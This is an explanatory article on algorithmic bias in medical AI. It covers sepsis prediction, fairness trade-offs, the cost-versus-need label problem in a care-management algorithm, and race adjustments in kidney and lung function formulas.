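# Algorithmic Bias in Medical AI: How It Passes from Designers and Societies into Care, Safety and the Allocation of Resources

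## How medical AI is built and what counts as bias in it

Algorithmic bias in medical AI is a systematic error or difference in a system's output that disadvantages a group of patients without medical justification. Most research on it compares groups by race, ethnicity, sex, age or income. The systems are programs that find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to new ones. Those records come from health services that have treated some groups worse than others, and developers choose what a system predicts and which data it uses, so its output can pass old inequalities on to new patients. Output can also differ between groups for sound medical reasons, and much of the work in this field is distinguishing those differences from bias.

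### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number, calculated from a patient's record, that estimates the chance of an event such as an unplanned return to hospital or sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. An image model takes a scan or photograph and returns a finding, such as a suspected tumour on a chest X-ray. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Hospitals mostly use LLMs for ambient documentation, in which a tool captures the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to review.

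All three are now common in the United States. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, about 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, 55% to help interpret medical images and 73% for ambient documentation (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Generative AI, the wider category that includes LLMs, had reached 77% of hospitals, up from 31.5% a year earlier (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). Image models dominate the market for approved devices. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* puts radiology's share at nearly 80% of the more than 1,200 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by April 2026. Doctors also use language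 models on their own initiative. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of respondents used AI to summarise research and standards of care.

These figures count hospitals and doctors, not patients, and they include hospitals that run only one model on one ward. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to use any AI, after adjusting for other characteristics. Some patients are therefore less exposed than others to whatever good or harm the tools do.

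### One score from design to bedside

The Epic Sepsis Model is a convenient example because outside researchers have examined it closely. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

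Design starts with a problem and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so someone must choose a definition that a computer can apply. The second Epic model learns from the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as having sepsis if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened at around the same time. Medicare uses a different definition for quality reporting, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a third for surveillance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The sepsis rate was 2.9% under Sepsis-3, 1.2% under the Medicare definition and 2.0% under the surveillance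 definition.

The developer's choice of label therefore decides who counts as ill. Social inequality can also affect the labels, because a septic patient whom nobody cultures or treats appears in the data as a patient without sepsis. If clinicians miss sepsis more often in one group, the model will learn to predict less sepsis in that group. Some labels are proxies for another quantity, as when a care-management algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

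The next step is to collect the model's data on vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medication and earlier use of care, which are not recorded at random. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* points out that clinicians often order a test only after they suspect an illness, so the data reflect their suspicions as well as the patient's biology. The first Epic model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which that version caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Data can also be missing in non-random ways. Miliard's *Yale study shows how AI bias worsens healthcare disparities* describes a Yale review that lists diagnosis codes among such data. A patient with little access to care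 will usually have a less complete record.

Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible across the whole data set. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Because errors are summed over everyone, mistakes about a small group add little to the total, and the model can apply a pattern that holds for the majority to people it does not fit. Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems*, call this aggregation bias. Their example is older heart-risk models that were built mainly on men's data and underdiagnosed heart attacks in women.

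The finished model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score is not a probability, so a 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk, and each hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare one of 37. At thresholds set this way, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients at the four health systems had sepsis. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. A hospital that copies its threshold from elsewhere may miss many of its own cases, and a single threshold within one hospital can likewise miss many cases in a particular group of patients.

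Much then depends on the judgment of the clinicians who use the score. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Local resources also matter, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back. For that reason, the researchers had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic encounters, depending on the site. Where laboratory access is poor, more patients will fall ill before the model can help them.

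The model's use also affects the records used to train later versions. An alert may prompt a clinician to order a culture and antibiotics, and both orders are part of the label. If one group receives fewer alerts than its illness warrants, its patients may get fewer cultures and look healthier in the next version's training data. Wong and colleagues checked for an overall shift after the new model went live and found sepsis rates in line with historical ones. However, all four systems had already been running the old model, so the historical rates don't provide a baseline without alerts.

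In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% evaluated all or most of them, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025).

### When a group difference is a bias

A disparity is a difference in care or health between groups of patients, whatever its cause. Algorithmic bias is a fault in a system's output, and either can exist without the other.

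At Mass General Brigham, 3.6% of men's encounters and 2.4% of women's met the Sepsis-3 definition, and the median age was 69 for patients with sepsis and 55 for those without. If those differences are real, a good sepsis score should flag men and older people more often. Making it flag both sexes at the same rate would mean missing men with sepsis or raising needless alarms about women without it. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) argues more generally that equal rates of positive predictions are unsatisfactory when the true prevalence of a condition differs. This holds even where the higher prevalence results from poverty or poor earlier care and may be unjust, because the patients are ill now and an accurate flag helps them.

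The figures by race are harder to interpret. The Sepsis-3 rate was 2.1% for Black patients and 3.3% for White patients. The Black patients may have been younger on average, or may have come to the emergency department more often with minor complaints, in which case a lower average score would be medically right. Or clinicians may have taken fewer cultures from Black patients who were equally sick, in which case the label understates their illness. The rates alone are not enough to choose between these explanations.

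Tests of the model itself found few problems. Dutta and colleagues found that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 92% of the time among Black patients and 88% of the time among White patients. In the audit by Wong and colleagues, performance varied with each group's underlying sepsis rate, and no group defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity departed markedly from that pattern. These results are reassuring, but both teams compared the score with the recorded label, so neither test could reveal illness that the label had missed in one group.

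### Measures of fairness, and why they conflict

Researchers use several measures to compare a model's performance across groups. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the model correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it wrongly flags. Both start from the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not know. For a clinician who sees only the flag, the useful measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Calibration applies the same idea to each value of a score. A score is calibrated across groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to.

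When a disease is more common in one group than another, a model generally cannot have the same detection rate, the same false-alarm rate and the same share of flagged patients who are ill in both groups. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. A model catches 80% of the sick in each group, and half of the patients it flags in each group are ill. It then wrongly flags 20% of the healthy people in group A, but only about 9% of those in group B.

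| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy in total | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 160/800 = 20% | 80/900 = 8.9% |

A healthy member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy member of group B, although the model detects illness equally well in both groups and a flagged person is equally likely to be ill in either. Suppose the developer raises group B's false-positive rate to 20% without changing its sensitivity. The model then flags 180 healthy members of group B, so only 80 of the 260 people flagged in that group are ill, and the group's PPV drops from 50% to 31%.

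Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. If p is the prevalence in a group, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If a model has the same PPV and sensitivity for two groups but prevalence differs between them, its false-positive rates must differ too. Such a model would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for White patients as for Black patients at the sepsis rates Mass General Brigham recorded. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Its defenders replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides had the numbers right, and the two findings were bound to occur together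 because recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a parallel result for scores that have no threshold, and named medical testing among its applications. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for the sick in both groups, and the same average score for the healthy in both. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its prevalence p. If the sick average x and the healthy average y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Two groups can therefore share the same x and y only if they have equal prevalence, or if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. The proof does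 not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of doctors as much as to software.

Developers can still choose which fairness criteria to meet. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated model can still equalise one kind of error across groups, such as the share of sick patients it misses. But the result is no better than taking an existing model and randomising some of its predictions. In a hospital, that would mean deliberately giving some patients a worse estimate than the one available. Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In a simulated population of 20,000, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) equalised false-positive rates by lowering the threshold for the group with less disease, so its members were flagged at a lower risk than everyone else.

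Which measure should take priority depends on the use. The same work suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against one threshold. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating a gap in false-positive rates as unfair in itself. One problem is that the rate depends on who is in the group. If a clinic screened many more low-risk people from group A, the group's false-positive rate would fall, but the healthy people already flagged would be no better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same effect in the courts and warns that calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. A score that gave every member of a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its sickest patients.

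The theorem does not explain every gap between groups. If a model catches 80% of the sick in one group and 60% in another, and its flags are equally reliable in both, different prevalence does not by itself make the shortfall unavoidable. The cause may be thin data or poor measurement, which a developer can address. The theorem also assumes that the label is correct. Where the label undercounts illness in one group, a score can be perfectly calibrated to the label and still direct care away from people who are sick.

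## Predicting cost instead of need

A commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help is the best-known case of a score that predicts what it was trained to predict but still misdirects care. It was trained to predict each patient's medical spending in the coming year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The team could trace the cause of this gap as well as measure it because they had data that outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product, including the model's inputs and scores and the patients' actual spending and later health.

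### The programme and its patients

The extra help was a high-risk care management programme. Such programmes give people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, to try to prevent crises that would put them in hospital. Places are expensive, so health systems use scores to ration them. By industry estimates, they apply these scores to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

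The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves people over 65. Each year the model used the previous year's insurance claims to score every patient. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs, but the inputs specifically excluded race.

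The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Estimates based on earlier trials and long-term studies, not on deaths counted in this sample, associate these differences with death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

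A count of diagnosed conditions can understate how sick patients are, because they must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) concede this in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations auditing their own algorithms, and add that even blood pressure goes unrecorded in people who do not see a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true gap was wider than one condition.

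### How an accurate prediction understated need

The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated across the two groups. It was calibrated, or nearly so, for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the model's predictions with cost, its own label, would have found little wrong. But the score was not calibrated for the number of chronic conditions at the thresholds the hospital used to allocate places.

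Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year after adjusting for the number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 after adjusting for the specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Even a model that predicts cost perfectly can underestimate the needs of patients on whom less is spent. Suppose a health system spends $4,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $3,000 on patients in group B. A patient from group A with three conditions and a patient from group B with four will both cost $12,000. The model gives them the same score, although the patient from group B is sicker. More data or a better algorithm would not fix this, because the error comes from using cost as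 the target. Removing race from the inputs would not help either, because past costs, procedures and diagnoses already reflect the lower spending.

Overall, Black patients had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and slightly higher average scores (52nd percentile against 50th). But they also had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, against 1.20 for White patients. Because they had nearly 60% more chronic conditions but only 12% higher costs, the model ranked them slightly higher when their illness warranted a much higher rank.

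Since everyone in the sample had insurance, lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty accounts for part of it, because distance, transport, and the demands of jobs and child care make it harder to get care. They also point to discrimination and mistrust, and cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The study does not estimate how much of the $1,801 difference is due to each cause.

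### What the 46.5% figure means

The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation. The researchers took a White patient just above a threshold and a Black patient below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, the two swapped places. The researchers repeated the swaps until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, so about 29 of every 100 places changed hands. (The figures are the share of selected patients who are Black. They are not the share of Black patients who get help, as some summaries imply.)

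The exercise rests on assumptions that inflate the number or make it unattainable in practice. It measures need by counting chronic conditions, so an underactive thyroid counts as much as heart failure. It also uses the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the score was meant to predict, which are unknown when the score is calculated. Most importantly, it never replaces a healthier patient above the threshold with a sicker White patient below it. White patients made up 88% of the sample, and many of them must have been in that position, so a rule that chose the sickest people would admit them too.

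The 46.5% therefore expresses the size of the health gap at the threshold and is not a forecast of what a better model would select. The researchers went on to build such models in the same study, and their results are a more realistic guide.

### Changing the label

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. None of the models used race, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and how many of those patients were Black.

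| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.7%, between the first model and the third. The models differed much less in how well they predicted each outcome. A developer who compared them on ordinary measures of accuracy could reasonably have picked any of the three, without noticing that the choice would decide who got into the programme. (The 14.1% is lower than the commercial product's 17.7% because the researchers trained their cost model on the hospital's own patients, whereas the product had learned from national data.)

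After finishing this work, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

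This is good evidence that a developer can remove most of the measured gap without any special fairness technique, but weaker evidence about the effect on patients. The study measured the gap in chronic conditions, and the new label included a prediction of health, so some improvement was likely from the start. Readers cannot tell from the 84% figure how many more Black patients would receive a place. The researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on the year's health measures, which would have distorted their comparison, but they did not estimate how much health people lost by being passed over.

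The *Playbook* calls the general fault label choice bias, meaning that the variable a model predicts (its actual target) differs from what its users want to know (the ideal target). In their work with dozens of insurers, hospitals and other organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues found this more often than they found models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for one group. They also found the same problem with cost predictions at other organisations. In another of their examples, a model meant to predict new heart failure actually predicts whether an insurer will receive a billing code for it. Standard checks against the existing label miss such errors, so finding them requires defining the ideal target and measuring it separately.

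### What doctors did with the score

A high score did not guarantee a place. Only 1.3% of the yearly observations in the sample led to enrolment, although 3% of scores lie above the 97th percentile by definition. Enrolment also depended on doctors' judgment and on administrative rules about a patient's clinic, nursing-home residence and continuity of insurance. The researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

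| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest patients (as predicted) among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated race-blind enrolment by choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Black patients' share of actual enrolment was 0.9 percentage points higher than under random choice, whereas choosing the sickest patients at each score would have made it 8.6 points higher. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, since their own test found that the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

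Perhaps more surprisingly, the last column shows that enrolled patients were no sicker than a random draw of patients with similar scores, so human review was not picking out the sickest people of any race. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices, such as a patient's willingness to take part, and the simulations could not account for those reasons or for all the administrative hurdles. Still, a hospital could not have counted on its doctors to make up for the score's faults here, and patients below the 55th percentile did not get their review at all.

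### The vendor, the regulators and the industry

The paper did not name the product, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which hospitals buy from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It said the program also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care for doctors to address. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* (2019) reports that Optum was meanwhile working with the researchers on a correction. Eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment to Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019).

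New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, asking the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, called the discriminatory results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone intended them. The *Playbook* draws a parallel with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. The Court held that a prison system discriminated against women by using minimum height and weight as proxies for the strength its guards needed, when it could have tested strength directly.

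NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reports in *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* that the researchers hoped other manufacturers would make similar corrections and offered to help them free of charge. Change was at best partial. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today." He said that letters from Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker to large insurers had had a great impact, but that many developers still sold cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs."

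Obermeyer's testimony named no products and gave no count, so it doesn't show how much of the market has changed its labels, or whether Impact Pro has. He also co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms, which gives him a stake in the subject, though he described the evaluation service as free and philanthropically funded. He proposed that Medicare and other public programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the output predicts, and that they check its accuracy on independent data, overall and in each protected group. Buyers could do this without seeing inside the model. In June 2026 he returned to the question in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), which covers how far the industry has come since his study.

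### When saving money is the purpose

UnitedHealth's reply has more merit than its critics allowed. Hospitals had begun to sign contracts in which insurers pass on some of the financial risk of patients' care, which gave those hospitals good reason to want spending forecasts. The 2019 study calls the choice of cost reasonable. The programme existed at least partly to reduce costs, and the patients who will cost the most might offer the largest savings. Cost is also convenient because insurers' data already contain it in a clean form. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

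Total cost is a doubtful target even for a hospital that only wants to save money, because care management saves money by preventing emergencies and tends to raise spending on primary care and home health services. In the label experiments, the top group selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs and was 21.0% Black. The top group selected by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs and was 14.1% Black. The model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the total-cost model at finding avoidable costs, with 18.2%. On these figures, a hospital could pursue savings and reduce the racial gap at the same time.

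That does not fully remove the conflict. Predicting chronic conditions selected a group that was 26.7% Black, so a hospital that puts savings first would still choose somewhat different people from one that puts illness first. The "avoidable" category is also too broad, because it includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, and some of those would happen whatever the nurses did.

Cost and health labels share a weakness, because the patient at greatest risk is not necessarily the one a programme can help most. A person whose kidneys are about to fail may be very ill and expensive to treat, yet gain little from extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal model would estimate how much each patient would benefit, which is a harder problem of cause and effect. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that patients with the greatest needs will benefit the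 most. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the same objection to risk prediction in general. His example is a college that predicts which students will drop out. One student is struggling academically and another plans to leave to found a company, and only the first has much use for extra tutoring. If he is right, a health label improves on cost but is still a proxy for how much each patient would benefit.

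Narayanan also objects to how such targets are chosen. Automated decisions need an objective set in advance, often by the technologists building the model, who may choose whatever is technically convenient. A health system might defend putting savings ahead of sickness, but it would have to make that choice knowingly. The *Playbook* describes a manager who calls a tool a "risk engine" but cannot say which variable it predicts. That variable, next year's spending, appears only in the developer's promotional material.

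Some algorithms are meant to predict spending rather than health. Under Medicare Advantage, which covers more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries and accounts for over $450 billion a year, Medicare pays private insurers a fixed sum in advance for each person they enrol. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that a formula adjusts this payment to the person's expected spending, so that insurers have less reason to seek out cheap patients and avoid expensive ones. But if insurers have spent less on a group than its illness warranted, a formula fitted to that spending will pay them less to care for that group in future.

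## Race written into clinical formulas

The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use patients' race, but some other medical formulas use it explicitly. They include a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report that at least 42 clinical calculators take race or ethnicity as an input.

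Most of these calculators are simple statistical models. Researchers measure hundreds or thousands of people, choose the characteristics that might matter, and fit an equation with a few terms. Designers included race because they believed, sometimes on weak evidence, that Black and White people's bodies differ. The calculators' results go into patients' electronic records, where newer AI systems use them as data.

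### A multiplier for kidney function

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of plasma the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly takes an infusion and carefully timed samples. Laboratories therefore estimate it (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that came into wide use. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

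eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

Under the race-adjusted formula for estimating kidney function (eGFR), a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68 got a result of 18.0 if his record said he was White and 20.9 if it said he was Black. US patients can start to gain waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, so only the White man qualified, despite identical blood tests. A Black patient had to deteriorate until the unadjusted figure was 17.3, a delay of about 11 months for someone losing 3 points a year.

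*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the multiplier to a 1999 equation that raised Black patients' results by 21%. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex. The designers supported the adjustment by stating that Black people have more muscle on average, but the studies they cited had unrepresentative samples and no validated measure of muscle. Staff on the study behind the equation had also assigned race by skin colour and counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other participants as White. The CKD-EPI team kept race as a candidate predictor, found that Black participants' measured GFR was 15.9% higher at the same creatinine level, age and sex, and set its own multiplier to match.

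The pattern in the data was real, but it was weak support for a rule covering every Black patient. Many of the Black participants came from one trial of people with high blood pressure. That trial excluded people with diabetes, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000. Diet and medication also affect creatinine, and the equation accounted for neither. If the multiplier reflected something common to people of African descent, it should also have worked outside the United States. But Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in which the equation performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and in which the multiplier substantially overestimated Black patients' kidney function in two European groups.

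*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the adjustment and treats the argument over muscle as irrelevant. This is right on the narrow statistical point, because a correction can reduce average error even if its designers explained it wrongly. Without a sound explanation, though, nobody can tell which patients the correction fits.

### The race-free equation and its errors

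Some hospitals chose the quickest remedy, which was to drop the multiplier and give Black patients the result that anyone else would get. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* projected that dropping it would class about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease. In 2021 CKD-EPI instead refitted the equation to the same data without a race term. Under the new equation, the 50-year-old man gets 19.2, whatever his race.

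The group compared the options with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error of each option.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
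| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. The 2021 creatinine equation, which leaves out race, makes them look sicker than they are and makes everyone else's look healthier, and the gap in error between the groups is more than twice as wide as before. There is a reasonable case for erring in this direction, because Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, and a late diagnosis can keep them from getting a transplant. But an estimate that is too low can also lead doctors to overestimate kidney damage and withhold drugs that patients could have taken safely.

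CKD-EPI projected that the 2021 equation would classify about 620,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease and remove the diagnosis from about 3.15 million other adults, correctly in some cases and wrongly in others. *Retaining Race* warns that ten million non-Black people may be disqualified from treatment, about three times the number CKD-EPI projected would lose a diagnosis. At the transplant threshold, the same shift means that a 50-year-old White man whose old result was 19 now gets 20.3 and has to wait until his kidneys are worse.

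Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, removes much of this conflict, as the last row of the table shows. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* likewise found that leaving race out of creatinine estimates caused systematic misclassification, while using cystatin C made race unnecessary. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study published in 2026, only partly supports this. It found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black than for White people, and it found no evidence of such a difference for any equation containing cystatin C. But dropping the old multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients in England, which supports the suspicion that the American figure of 15.9% does not apply well in other countries.

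### Giving back lost waiting time

Replacing the equation does not help patients who already joined the transplant list late because of the old one. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the eGFR threshold of 20 sooner when the calculation left out the race multiplier. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, required race-free estimates for new listings from mid-2022. From 5 January 2023, it also required hospitals to search their lists for Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed and backdate their waiting time, according to its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

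Lapid reported for Reuters in March 2026 that 21,119 Black candidates had received waiting-time credit by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years, which is large compared with the average wait of three to five years. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates, a design that HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) calls quasi-experimental. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited candidates received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have received one without the credit, so the number of extra transplants is smaller.

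The study found no significant change for other candidates, and White patients still had the highest transplant rate. But a deceased donor's kidney can go to only one person, so moving 21,119 people up a queue must move some others down. The study could easily have missed a small delay for each of them, because total transplants were rising over the period and the effect was spread over a much larger group. A commentary published with the study therefore went a little too far in taking the result as a sign that the policy had harmed nobody of another race.

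Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some may have learned that they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Others had been tested but lacked the paperwork. Of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, 109 got time back and another 104 lacked the required laboratory records, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. The remedy therefore worked best for patients who had seen doctors regularly and whose records had survived, and it probably missed many of those with the poorest access to care.

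### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, many laboratories also lowered the expected value for Black patients. The first person to report spirometry results by race was Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor who claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lungs.

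Suppose the expected volume for a White man is 4.0 litres. A 1974 study of asbestos workers proposed a correction factor of 1.132, which puts the expected volume for a Black man of the same age and height at about 3.5 litres. If both men breathe out 3.0 litres, the White man reaches 75% of his expected volume and the Black man 85%. With a cutoff of 80%, only the White man's lungs count as abnormal. If pollution or dangerous work has damaged Black people's lungs more often, the correction treats the damage as normal. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that the correction may also keep Black patients from getting disability benefits.

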